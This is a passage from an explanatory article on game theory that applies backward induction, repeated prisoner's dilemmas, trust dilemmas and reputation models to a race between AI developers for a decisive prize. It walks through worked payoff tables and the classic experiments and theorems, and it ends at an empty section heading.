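# Endgame unraveling in technology races that end with a decisive prize

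## What it means for a race to end with a decisive prize

Endgame unraveling is the collapse of cooperation between rivals who know their dealings will end and reason backward from that end. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. It is relevant to technology races because the people in them often expect a winner.

Suppose two companies are developing the same powerful technology. Each would benefit from slowing down to allow more time for testing, provided the other did too. Both also expect that one of them will soon win a prize that ends the rivalry. In the case that now gets the most attention, the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if their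 competitors paused too, according to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh.

According to the unraveling claim, two companies will race even if both would prefer to go slowly. In the last round before someone takes the prize, neither company has a future relationship to protect, so both go as fast as they can. Both foresee this, so they gain nothing by holding back in the round before, and they go as fast as they can in that round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

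How much of this is true depends on the payoffs, what the companies know about the end of the race, and what winning does for the winner.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the threat of retaliation

In a single round, each developer can either *restrain*, developing at the slower, safer pace, or *race*, developing as fast as possible. Game theorists call these options "cooperate" and "defect". The table below gives example payoffs, with developer A's number first in each cell.

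| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had restrained.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025) defines the game by the strict order of its payoffs, from highest to lowest: the temptation to defect alone (here 5), the reward for joint cooperation (3), the punishment for joint defection (1), and the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone (0). Many authors also require the reward to be at least the average of the temptation and the sucker's payoff, so that the players cannot do better by taking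 turns exploiting each other. That average is 2.5 here, so the example meets this condition too.

Rivals rarely meet only once. In a repeated game, they play the same *stage game* round after round, and each can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. The harshest such response is *grim trigger*, which means restraining until the rival races once, then racing forever. Against a rival who follows it, a developer who races first gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). For a developer who values later points as much as present ones, racing first breaks even if one round follows and loses points overall if two or more follow.

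The mathematician John Nash made this point in the early 1950s, when he commented on an experiment by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation. They had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. Nash distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games of indefinite length, and noted that grim trigger is an equilibrium in the indefinite game, meaning that neither player gains by abandoning it while the other keeps to it.

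Restraint between selfish players thus depends on retaliation, which is possible only if the game continues after a breach and the victim notices it. The RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) stress in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that a country can punish a rival's acceleration only if it has some way to detect it.

### Two rounds, solved backward

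Now suppose both developers know they will play exactly twice. *Backward induction* solves a game from its last decision back to its first, so the analysis starts with round two. Each developer enters round two with 0, 1, 3 or 5 points from round one. It keeps those points whichever option it chooses, so they do not change which option scores higher. Round two is therefore an ordinary single prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers race and get 1 point each.

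In round one, each developer knows that it will get 1 point in round two regardless, so its total payoff will be its round-one payoff plus 1.

| Totals over both rounds | B restrains now | B races now |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains now** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **A races now** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is again the better reply to either action, earning 6 points instead of 4 or 2 instead of 1. Both players race twice and finish with 2 points each. Restraint in both rounds would have given them 6 each.

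Retaliation can't sustain restraint here. A could announce a grim trigger: "I restrain now, and I will restrain again in round two unless you race." If B believed this, B would restrain in round one and race in round two, for 3 + 5 = 8 points. A can work that out, and so has no reason to keep the promise about round two. A's threat to race in round two doesn't deter B either, because A will race then whatever B does in round one. Game theorists formalize this reasoning with the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating after any history of play. In the only such equilibrium of the two-round game, both players race in both rounds.

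David Hume described the same trap long before such tables existed, using the example of two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. The farmer whose corn ripens second refuses to help today because he expects no help in return tomorrow. As a result, he says, "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security."

The argument depends heavily on the last round being a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone were so dangerous, even for the racer, that its payoff fell from 5 to 2, restraint would be the best reply to restraint (3 against 2), while racing would still be the best reply to racing (1 against 0). Two players who trusted each other could then restrain in the last round, and the unraveling would not start. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma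 of this kind and not a prisoner's dilemma. In Abraham and colleagues' RAND model, it can be either, depending on whether the gain from going faster than the rival exceeds the shared harm from a riskier technology. In the running example the gain is assumed to be larger, which gives the unraveling argument its best chance of holding.

### A date, a random event or a finish line

People who say that a race is about to end may mean quite different things, and backward induction gives different results depending on the meaning.

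The end can be a fixed date, such as the day an agreement expires, so that the players know how many rounds there will be. The two-round calculation assumes this kind of ending. It also requires the number of rounds to be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Swistak, 2025) states that a finite game whose length is common knowledge has a single, inefficient equilibrium, just as the one-round game does.

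The race can also end at random. After each round, the game continues with *continuation probability* p, and with *arrival probability* 1 − p somebody wins the prize and the game stops. Abraham and colleagues model AGI this way. They object to the standard repeated game because they see AGI as a one-time event that ends the game once a country develops it. If the arrival probability is 10%, the players expect ten rounds on average, and if ten rounds pass without a winner, they still expect ten more. The players never know in advance which round will be the last, so they can't use backward induction, which starts from a known last round.

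Restraint can still fail when the end is random. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls p the "shadow of the future", and as p falls toward zero the game comes to resemble a single round, in which racing wins. Whether restraint holds therefore depends on how likely another round is and how much a player stands to lose in it. A forecast that AGI will probably arrive within three years shortens the *horizon*, the number of rounds the players expect still to play, but the players still don't know which round is the last.

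The end can also be a finish line, which the players' own progress brings nearer. Suppose the prize goes to the first developer to complete ten steps, and a developer takes one step per round when it restrains itself and two when it races. If both restrain themselves, the race lasts ten rounds. If both race, it lasts five. The players can see the end coming, as they can with a fixed date, but its timing depends on what they do. After four rounds of joint racing, both have completed eight steps and can see that the next round is the last. After four rounds of joint restraint, both have completed four, and even a developer that starts racing at once needs three more rounds. Restraint therefore leaves more rounds for retaliation than racing does.

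Economists have studied such contests as patent races, and Fudenberg and Koh credit a 1983 paper by Fudenberg and colleagues with introducing races of several stages. In the RAND model, by contrast, going faster changes who is likely to win but not the probability that AGI arrives. The RAND paper treats this as a simplification and suggests that a growing stock of knowledge might make AGI more likely with each round, which would make its random arrival somewhat more like a finish line.

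### What the prize changes

Restraint collapsed in the two-round example even though there was no prize, so a known end is enough to cause the collapse. A *decisive prize* is a reward at the end of the race so large that it outweighs what the players earn along the way and lets the winner stop caring about later retaliation. Adding one changes the game in three ways.

**A decisive prize increases the gain from racing alone in the final round.** Suppose the final round carries a prize of 20 points. A developer that races alone is certain to win it, while two developers that make the same choice each have an even chance, worth 10 points. Each developer now gets 13 points if both show restraint and 11 if both race. If only one races, it gets 25 and the other still gets 0. The gain from racing when the other developer shows restraint has grown from 2 points to 12.

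In theory this makes no difference to a known last round, since a gain of 2 was already enough, but it may matter a great deal to real players. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes work on players who ignore small differences in their total payoff. In a long game with a fixed length, such players can restrain in all but the last few rounds, because they forgo few points relative to the total. Even players who ignore a gain of 2 points may well act on a gain of 12.

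The temptation to accelerate depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser, and on how much acceleration improves the odds of winning. In the RAND model, the winner of AGI receives A and the other country receives B, which is also positive because the loser can adopt the technology later. A country that restrains against an accelerating rival wins with probability x, between zero and one half. The expected gain from accelerating alone, before accounting for the added risk, is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Even a huge prize creates little temptation if the loser shares in most of it, or if going faster barely improves the odds of coming first. With x = 0 and A − B = 20, the gain is 10, which is the amount the prize added to the temptation in the example above.

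**A decisive prize removes later punishment.** After an ordinary last round, the players can still affect each other. Two firms that have finished a joint project may still meet as competitors in another market or as opponents in court, where each can punish the other for what it did. A decisive prize removes these opportunities too. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who bluntly denies that the loser could respond in kind: "You can't suddenly build your own in retaliation." He concludes, "Winner takes all".

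Whether AGI would be such a prize is in dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting and overwhelming superiority over the losers. If they are right, AGI is a round with an unusually large payoff, and players can still punish one another in later rounds. But players act on their beliefs about the prize, even if those beliefs are wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the winner's ability to exploit a lead as a key open issue, and warns that worry about this alone could push otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

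**A decisive prize makes an early lead valuable.** In the plain repeated game, past rounds affect later ones only through the players' memory of them. When the player who is ahead at the end wins a prize, progress made in earlier rounds also counts toward winning it. In a laboratory game from *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), for example, two companies choose each round between a Safe action, worth 1 unit of progress, and an Unsafe one, worth 1.5. The race stops after a hidden number of rounds. The company with more accumulated progress then receives 100 points, or the two companies split them if they are tied.

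Suppose one company plays Unsafe once, early on, and the other never does. The first company earns 2.4 points in that round instead of 1. It also finishes half a unit ahead, which raises its prize from 50 points to 100. To discourage Unsafe play, the designers added a risk that the winner loses everything it has earned, and each Unsafe choice raises that risk. Companies earn much less from the rounds than from the prize. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which uses the same game, two companies that always play Safe can expect 59 points each, including 50 from splitting the prize.

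Companies are therefore tempted to cheat before the final round too. Retaliation is also less effective than it was. If the other company responds to the breach with grim trigger and both play Unsafe from then on, both advance 1.5 units a round and the cheater keeps its half-unit lead to the end. The victim can catch up only by moving faster than the cheater.

Secrecy makes it more attractive for a firm to break away from a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that see each other's internal capabilities only after a delay, when the firms deploy them. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond.

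## A prisoner's dilemma with a known last round

The two-round calculation extends to a race of any length, provided both developers know the length. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa presented the general argument in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. The version below uses the example payoffs and a race of n rounds.

1. In round n, both developers race and get 1 point each, whatever they did before, just as in the second round of the two-round game.
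2. Now take any earlier round k, and suppose both developers will race in every round after it, whatever happens in round k. The later rounds are then worth n − k points to each of them. Adding that constant to every cell leaves racing ahead, by 2 points against a rival that restrains and by 1 point against a rival that races.
3. Step 2 holds for round n − 1, then for round n − 2, and so on down to round 1.

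In a hundred-round race, both developers finish with 100 points, but each would have earned 300 if both had shown restraint in every round. Restraint unravels as completely in a thousand-round race as in a two-round one.

A shorter proof covers every equilibrium, including those that depend on threats nobody would carry out. If a pair of strategies leads to any restraint, there is a last round in which a player restrains. That player would gain at least 1 point by racing in that round instead, and would lose nothing afterward, because both players were already going to race in every later round. The strategies are therefore not an equilibrium.

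The step-by-step proof works only if the last round is common knowledge. If A plans for ten rounds and B suspects that A is planning for twelve, B can't count on A to race in round ten. The stage game must also have only one equilibrium, as a prisoner's dilemma does, so that Step 1 can establish what rational players do in the last round whatever happened earlier. If the stage game had two equilibria, the players could let earlier conduct decide which one they play in the last round.

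The most demanding requirement is common knowledge that both players are rational, meaning that each picks the action with the higher expected payoff. In the last round, A only has to be rational itself. In the round before, A must also know that B is rational to be sure that B will race at the end. One round earlier still, A must know that B knows that A is rational. Each extra round adds another level of knowledge, so a hundred-round game requires 99 levels.

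### The RAND trial of 1950

Flood and Dresher ran a hundred-round game of this kind at RAND in January 1950, before anyone had published the proof. They wanted to show that the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone, would not always predict behavior well (Holt and Roth, *The Nash equilibrium*, 2004). The payoffs below, with Player 1's first, come from *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a Stanford University web page about the trial.

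| | Player 2 restrains | Player 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 restrains** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1 races** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

The game favored Player 2, but it was still a prisoner's dilemma. If both players had raced in all hundred rounds, Player 1 would have earned 0 points and Player 2 would have earned 50, compared with 50 and 100 if both had shown restraint every time.

Player 1 restrained 68 times and Player 2 restrained 78 times. From those counts, Player 1 must have earned between 33 and 44 points and Player 2 between 58 and 69, so both earned more than they would have in equilibrium. Player 1 at first expected both of them to race. Player 2 tried restraint first, and Player 1 joined in after about ten moves. Player 1 still raced occasionally after that, unhappy at earning less than his partner, and Player 2 punished him on the next move. "He can't stand success," Player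 2 wrote in his log. According to a story by the economist Barkley Rosser, reprinted by Econlib (2013), one player was the economist Armen Alchian and the other was a mathematician, who cooperated first. That would make Alchian Player 1.

The last moves matter most for the unraveling argument. Both players saw that they had no reason to restrain on move 100, and Player 1 worried about starting to race too late. Both restrained from move 83 through move 98. Player 1 raced on move 99, and both raced on move 100. Backward induction did affect their play, but before the last move it led only Player 1 to race, and only one move early.

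This trial involved only one pair of players, so it is weak evidence about people in general. But Raiffa ran his own informal experiments at around the same time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that neither his "tutored" nor his "untutored" subjects played in line with backward induction.

Commenting on a draft of Flood's report, Nash pointed out that the players' restraint over a hundred moves did not show that racing would be irrational in a single game. He also doubted that people could reason backward through a hundred moves, so he did not expect them to reach the equilibrium. Later theorists modeled this limit formally. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis studied players with limited computing power and found equilibria with frequent cooperation, since a simple enough player cannot count the rounds and so cannot save its betrayal for the end. This limit seems unlikely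 to sustain cooperation in a race between organizations, which can track how much time remains.

### A prize in the last round

Flood and Dresher's players had no more at stake on move 100 than on any other. Now suppose the last round also decides a prize, worth 100 points more to the winner than to the loser. If only one developer races, it wins the prize with probability 0.75. If both make the same choice, each wins with probability 0.5. The table below adds the expected prize to the usual payoffs for the last round.

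| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 53, 53 | 25, 80 |
| **A races** | 80, 25 | 51, 51 |

When the rival restrains itself, racing now gains 27 points instead of 2. The prize adds the extra 25 points, because being the only one to race raises the chance of winning by a quarter.

The larger temptation doesn't change the proof, but it makes restraint in the last round much harder to enforce. A fine of 3 points for racing would be enough to make restraint the better choice in that round if there were no prize, but with the prize the fine has to exceed 27 points.

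Racing itself can harm both developers, because an untested system might cause an accident. Suppose each loses c points in the last round if either of them races.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 53, 53 | 25 − c, 80 − c |
| **A races** | 80 − c, 25 − c | 51 − c, 51 − c |

If B races, A suffers the damage c whatever it does, so A does better by 26 points if it races too. If B restrains, A can prevent the damage by also restraining. A then gets 53 points from restraining and 80 − c from racing, so restraining is better once c exceeds 27. Above that level, the last round has two pure-strategy equilibria, one where both players restrain and one where both race. This makes the round a trust dilemma of the kind Katzke and Futerman describe.

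Unraveling can still start in such a game, but it need not. A developer restrains itself in the last round only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is at least 26/(c − 1). This threshold is about 90% when c is 30 and two thirds when c is 40, and it falls to one half only when c reaches 53. A shared danger that barely outweighs the temptation to race therefore gives little protection between rivals who distrust each other. If both expect racing at the end, the earlier rounds unravel as before.

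### How a bad ending can support good behavior

With two possible endings, the developers can threaten each other. In a ten-round race where c is 40, for example, the last round gives each developer 53 points if both restrain and 11 if both race. Their rule is to restrain as long as nobody has raced and, after any breach, to race in every remaining round, including the last.

If B raced in round nine, it would gain 2 points at once, but both developers would then race in the last round, where B would get 11 points instead of 53, a loss of 42. B would lose even more by racing in round five, because it would also lose 2 points in each of rounds six to nine. So both A and B show restraint. Unlike the threats in the plain two-round game, the threat to race after a breach is credible and makes a difference. It is credible because once both developers expect racing, racing is the best reply in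 every remaining round.

In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved that in a long enough repeated game with a known end, subgame-perfect equilibria can come close to almost any average payoff that is feasible and gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The main condition is that the stage game has at least two equilibria that differ in value for each player. A prisoner's dilemma fails this condition, which is why it unravels. Smith (1995) found the exact condition, which is weaker, in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*. With two players, only one needs to have two different equilibrium payoffs at the start, as long as that player's changes of action can then give the other something to lose.

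The 1985 theorem concerns the same game played repeatedly, whereas the race has an unusual last round. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) covers this case by treating any repeated game as a run of ordinary rounds followed by an "end-game" with its own payoffs. The result depends on whether the end-game has a good and a bad equilibrium whose payoffs are far enough apart. In the running example, a difference of more than 2 points is enough, since a developer can gain at most 2 points by racing first in an ordinary round. The two equilibria of the race's last round differ by c + 2 points, which is more than 29 whenever both exist.

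The last round only has to stop the unraveling in the final few rounds. In earlier rounds, the players can threaten each other with the loss of many rounds of restraint, as they would in a game without a known end. Benoît and Krishna also show that if players can vary their actions by small degrees, any difference between the endings, however slight, is enough. Developers can usually choose how fast to go on a sliding scale, so this version may describe them better than a choice between two speeds.

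Benoit and Krishna themselves raised a serious objection to this. Suppose B races in round nine. The rule now requires both developers to race in round ten and take 11 points each, when they could agree to overlook the violation and take 53 each, so A would lose as much as B by carrying out the punishment. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) studies which equilibria survive if players can always renegotiate in this way.

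If both developers know that they will always agree on the better ending, the last round is worth 53 points to each of them whatever happened before. Round nine is then an ordinary prisoner's dilemma again, so both race in it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. They race for nine rounds and show restraint only in the tenth. Restraint in the earlier rounds therefore depends on each developer believing that a breach would really destroy trust and leave both worse off.

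### Threats from a store and dollars on a table

Backward induction can also undo deterrence. The economist Reinhard Selten showed this in a 1978 article with the example of a chain store that has branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a potential competitor decides whether to enter the market. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the store gets 5. If it enters, the store can share the market, which gives them 2 each, or start a price war, which gives them both nothing.

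In the twentieth and last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market, and the last competitor enters. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore deter no one, so the store shares there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. All 20 competitors enter, and the store ends up with 40 points. Yet a store that fought the first three entrants and deterred the other 17 would earn 85. Competitors would seem wise to believe such a store's threat, but by the reasoning above they have no reason to.

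Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning". He linked it to difficulties with the finite prisoner's dilemma and concluded that explaining behavior in such games would require a theory of limited rationality. Trockel (1986) notes that the debate that followed centered on the credibility of threats. A developer that promises to match any acceleration by its rivals is in the chain store's position. Matching may be against its short-term interest each time, and if everyone knows when the last occasion to match will be, the promise unravels backward from that date.

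In 1981, the economist Robert Rosenthal took up Selten's example in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing, and the Chain Store*, which introduced what we now call the centipede game. In a simple version from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, two players take turns removing one or two bills from a stack of one-dollar bills. The game ends when somebody takes two or the stack runs out, and both players keep what they have taken.

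If the game starts with five bills and both players take one at a time until two are left, it is the second player's turn. He does better by taking both, finishing with $3 instead of $2. The first player foresees this and would take two bills on the turn before, for $3 instead of $2. The second player would therefore take two on his first turn, for $2 instead of $1. So the first player takes two bills at the start, leaving $3 on the table. With a hundred bills, he also takes two at the start, leaving $98.

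In one respect, the centipede game resembles a technology race more than the repeated prisoner's dilemma does. Taking two bills ends the game, much as seizing a decisive prize would end the race, so the other player has no turn in which to respond.

Rosenthal did not think players had to accept this outcome. He argued that each player should estimate how likely the other is to make each later choice and reason backward from those estimates, as a person would when making a decision alone under uncertainty. Suppose the first player takes one bill and plans to take two on her next turn. She ends up with $3 if her opponent also takes one, and $1 if he takes two. Taking two now would give her $2 for certain, so taking one gives her more on average if she thinks he is more likely than not to do the same.

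The threshold drops when the stakes grow faster. In another version, there are two piles, one of 4 coins and one of 1 coin. A player can take the larger pile or pass both to the other player, and the piles double with each pass. Taking now gives her 4 coins. If she passes, she gets 2 coins if the other player takes the larger pile at once, and can take 16 if he passes back. Passing is therefore justified if the chance that he passes back is at least one in seven.

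### What would a rational player think after a surprise?

Rosenthal's estimates allow for a rival who does something unexpected. Philosophers and game theorists found a deeper problem in how the unraveling proof treats unexpected moves. To show that A should race in round one, the proof has to establish what B would do in round two if A restrained. But according to the proof, no rational player restrains in round one, so B would have seen a move it had believed impossible. The proof assumes that B would still believe, as firmly as before, that A is rational.

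In their 1989 paper *The Backward Induction Paradox*, the philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden argued that two players may begin with a common belief in each other's rationality, but either can destroy that belief by cooperating. The backward induction proof holds only if the belief survives whatever the players do. Players who share the belief at the start are therefore not bound to conclude that they must defect throughout.

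Ken Binmore, another game theorist, made a similar point about the centipede game. The first player can know that taking the money at once is best only if she knows how the second player would react to a pass. His reaction would depend on how he explained the pass. He might think that she made a slip or that she always passes, and these explanations call for different replies. The assumption that both players are rational doesn't determine which explanation he should adopt.

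Some writers go further and call the assumptions self-defeating. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry traces this argument to work by Brian Skyrms and Cristina Bicchieri. Suppose A can work out that a suitable run of "irrational" restraint would lead a rational B to restrain as well for almost the whole game. The assumption that A is rational would then imply both that A should race throughout and that A would do better by showing restraint.

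Robert Aumann answered in 1995 with a theorem in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality*. It covers games like the centipede, in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. He proved that if the players have common knowledge of rationality before the game starts, they will reach the outcome that backward induction gives. He defined a rational player as one whose plan is sensible at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Players don't have to keep believing that a rival is rational after a surprising move, because under the theorem's assumptions nobody makes one. Binmore and Aumann continued the argument in print in 1996, and much of it concerned whether a definition that covers unreached points assumes too much.

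Much of the disagreement over the backward-induction proof comes from two readings of the condition that the players are rational and well informed. *Backward-Induction Arguments*, an article Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, distinguishes them. On the indicative reading, the players are in fact rational and well informed. This leaves open what they would expect if one of them had been cooperating, so the proof can fail. On the subjunctive reading, they would remain rational and well informed whatever had happened, and the proof works. The article favors the subjunctive reading but stresses that the result implies little about ordinary, imperfect players.

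That seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it weakens the argument considerably as a forecast.

A developer whose rival has held back for nine rounds has nine pieces of evidence about that rival, but in the proof none of them affects the developer's choice. Real executives and governments would take this evidence into account, and even a small doubt about the rival's type can be enough to restore cooperation.

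### Players who ignore small gains

Restraint can also survive among players who ignore small gains. Nash had described people as playing an "approximation" to an equilibrium. Roy Radner made that idea precise in a 1980 paper on collusion between firms with long but finite lives. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε in average payoff per round by changing its strategy.

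If both developers follow grim trigger throughout a hundred-round race without a prize, the most either can gain by cheating is 2 points, by racing only in round 100. That averages 0.02 points per round. Two developers who ignore gains that small can show restraint in all hundred rounds. Constant racing is also an equilibrium by this standard, so Radner's result shows that restraint is possible but not certain.

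Whether a gain counts as small depends on how it is measured, as Benoît and Krishna point out in their 1998 paper. A gain that is tiny as an average over a long game may be large as a total, or large relative to what is left of the game. Suppose that in every round the developers average the possible gain over the remaining rounds, including the current one, and ignore it if the average is at most 0.1. They then ignore a gain of 2 points while at least 20 rounds remain, so they can restrain for 81 rounds before racing for the last 19.

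A large prize makes the temptation to race in the last round hard to ignore by any of these measures. With the prize gap of 100 and no shared cost, racing alone in round 100 gains 27 points, or 0.27 per round averaged over the race. The race would have to last 1,350 rounds to bring that average down to 0.02. The gain is 7.7% of what a developer earns by restraining throughout, compared with 0.7% without the prize. This share rises to 31.5% with a prize gap of 1,000 and approaches one half as the prize grows further.

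Adding rounds can make a prize of fixed size small relative to the total payoff, but it cannot do this to a decisive prize. Benoît and Krishna's unified proof, which covers Radner's result, relies on end-game payoffs becoming negligible relative to those from the rest of the game.

How much the prize reduces restraint depends on when developers can influence who wins it. If only the last round affects who wins, the temptation to race in each earlier round is still 2 points. Developers who ignore a total gain of 2 can then hold back for 99 rounds and race only in the hundredth.

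Now suppose that the 0.75 chance of winning goes to whichever developer has raced in more rounds overall. Both will race in round 100, since a gain of 27 points is too large to ignore. In round 99, a developer that races alone gains 2 points at once and a lead that its rival cannot close, because the leader can race in round 100 too. That lead is worth another 25 points, so racing alone in round 99 also gains 27 points in total. The same is true in round 98 and every earlier round, so developers that would have ignored a gain of 2 points race from the start.

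## The 1982 model in which a small doubt about the rival restores cooperation

The unraveling proof depends on common knowledge that both developers are rational and selfish. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, asked what happens when this is almost true. They were troubled by experiments in which players often cooperated for much of a long game with a known end and earned more than they would have in equilibrium. They wanted to explain this while still assuming rational, self-interested players, and found that a small doubt in one player's mind about the other is enough to explain it.

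The model uses the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, repeated a known number of times. Developer B thinks A is probably selfish, but assigns a small probability q to A being a *committed type*, a player that follows a fixed rule whatever the payoffs. Here the rule is tit-for-tat, which means showing restraint in the first round and then copying the rival's previous move. A knows its own type, but B can only learn about it from what A does. B is selfish, and everyone knows it.

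Kreps and colleagues look for a *sequential equilibrium*, in which each player's plan is the best one at every point of the game given its beliefs at that point. Each player revises those beliefs by the rules of probability as it watches the other play.

### Why a selfish developer imitates tit-for-tat

If A is selfish, it has reason to keep B unsure whether it is a tit-for-tat player. Once it is common knowledge that A is selfish, the unraveling proof applies to the rest of the race, and both developers race in every remaining round. A would reveal that it is selfish by racing after B had restrained, or by restraining after B had raced, because a tit-for-tat player does neither.

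B can follow a cautious plan of restraining until A first races, then racing for good. If A is committed, B gets 3 points in every round. If A is selfish, B at worst restrains alone for one round and ends up 1 point below what it would get from constant joint racing. With n rounds left, the plan therefore gives B at least 2qn − 1 points more on average than joint racing, a margin that grows with n.

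A can work this out too. A tit-for-tat player never finishes more than 5 points behind its rival, so if B can expect a good total, A can secure nearly as much by playing tit-for-tat. Racing first would gain A a few points immediately, but then only 1 point a round. If enough rounds remain, tit-for-tat is better, and Kreps and colleagues prove that a selfish A then plays it with certainty.

Both types of A behave identically in the early rounds, so B learns nothing from A's restraint. If q was 10% at the start, then after fifty peaceful rounds B still thinks A is 90% likely to be selfish. B holds back anyway, because a selfish A is holding back too. This works even if the committed type doesn't exist, as long as B can't rule it out.

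A and B can still cooperate when B knows that A is selfish, if A isn't sure that B knows. A plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving B, and B pretends to be deceived because B also benefits from the pretense. The same thing happens when A knows that B knows, but B isn't sure that A does. Restraint until near the end is rational as long as A's selfishness isn't common knowledge, no matter how many levels up the doubt lies.

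### Why racing stays within a fixed number of rounds

The number of rounds in which anyone races has an upper limit that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the race. This limit includes a final stretch in which A may stop imitating B. Before that stretch A copies B, so B loses by every bout of racing. B loses least when it races for a single round and then returns to restraint, but even then it gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. In equilibrium B's total can't fall below what steady restraint would secure, which limits the number of bouts.

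With the example payoffs and q at 10%, the final stretch is 62 rounds long and the ceiling is about 330 rounds, whether the race lasts 400 rounds or 40,000. A stronger result holds for an equilibrium if no other equilibrium is better for one player and no worse for the other. In such an equilibrium, neither player races while more than 63 rounds remain.

These ceilings are loose, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge. For one set of payoffs, their formula allows up to ten rounds of racing even if B is certain that A plays tit-for-tat, though B would then race only in the last round.

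Cooperation still ends before the race does. In the last round, B races whatever it believes about A. A selfish A therefore gains nothing by appearing committed in the next-to-last round, and races there. B's choice in that round depends on whether it thinks A is committed. If A is committed, restraint brings B 3 points now and 5 in the last round, when A restrains and B races. Racing brings 5 now and 1 later, so restraint gains B 2 points overall. If A is selfish, restraint loses B 1 point. B therefore restrains only if it thinks the probability that A is committed is above one third.

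Starting from 10%, B can reach that level only if a selfish A would already have raced with a probability of at least 78%, which makes A's continued restraint real evidence that A is not selfish. So a selfish A has to start racing, with some probability, before the last two rounds. Kreps and colleagues call play near the end very complex and do not describe it in full.

### A simplified bound, with and without a prize

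A simpler committed type makes it easier to see how long a race has to be for a small doubt to restore cooperation. The figures below are illustrations using the running payoffs, not results from the 1982 paper. Suppose n rounds remain, including the current one, and B thinks that A follows grim trigger with probability q and otherwise races in every remaining round. B can race from now on, or restrain until A races or the last round comes and race from then on.

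| B's total over n rounds | A follows grim trigger | A races throughout |
|---|---|---|
| **B races now** | n + 4 | n |
| **B restrains first** | 3n + 2 | n − 1 |

Restraint gains 2(n − 1) points against grim trigger and loses 1 point against a racer. Its average gain is positive when 2q(n − 1) > 1 − q, or equivalently when n > 1 + (1 − q)/(2q).

At q = 10% the threshold is 5.5, so B needs six rounds. With six rounds left, restraining first is worth 6.5 points on average and racing is worth 6.4. With five left, restraining first is worth 5.3 and racing 5.4, so racing is better. At q = 1% the threshold is 50.5, so B needs 51 rounds.

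The bound depends on the assumption that a selfish A is already racing. A might restrain in this round and race in the next, and then B would lose 3 points instead of 1 by restraining first. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, study a committed type much like grim trigger and allow for anything a selfish rival might do. They compare the most a player could get by deviating with the least it could expect from keeping to the plan. With the running example's payoffs, this stricter comparison requires 25 rounds at 10% and 250 at 1%.

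A prize can be added to the model by assuming that B loses a further ℓ points in each round in which it restrains alone, because its chance of winning falls. B then loses 1 + ℓ points instead of 1 by trusting a selfish A, and the threshold in the simple version becomes 1 + (1 − q)(1 + ℓ)/(2q). The comparison with grim trigger stays the same even if racing alone improves B's chances, because B races alone exactly once under either plan.

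With q at 10% and ℓ at 9, the threshold is 46 rounds. At 46 rounds, both plans are worth 46.4 points. In the earlier example where the prize favored whoever had raced more often, a player who fell one round behind lost 25 points. With that loss, the threshold rises to 118 rounds.

If a round is a month, 46 rounds is almost four years. A developer that expects the race to end in exactly three years has 36 rounds left, so a 10% chance that its rival is committed would not be enough. The probability would have to be above 12.5% if ℓ is 9, or above 27% if ℓ is 25. The mechanism can therefore still work when there is a prize, but it requires a much higher probability that the rival is committed.

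### Doubt about the rival's payoffs

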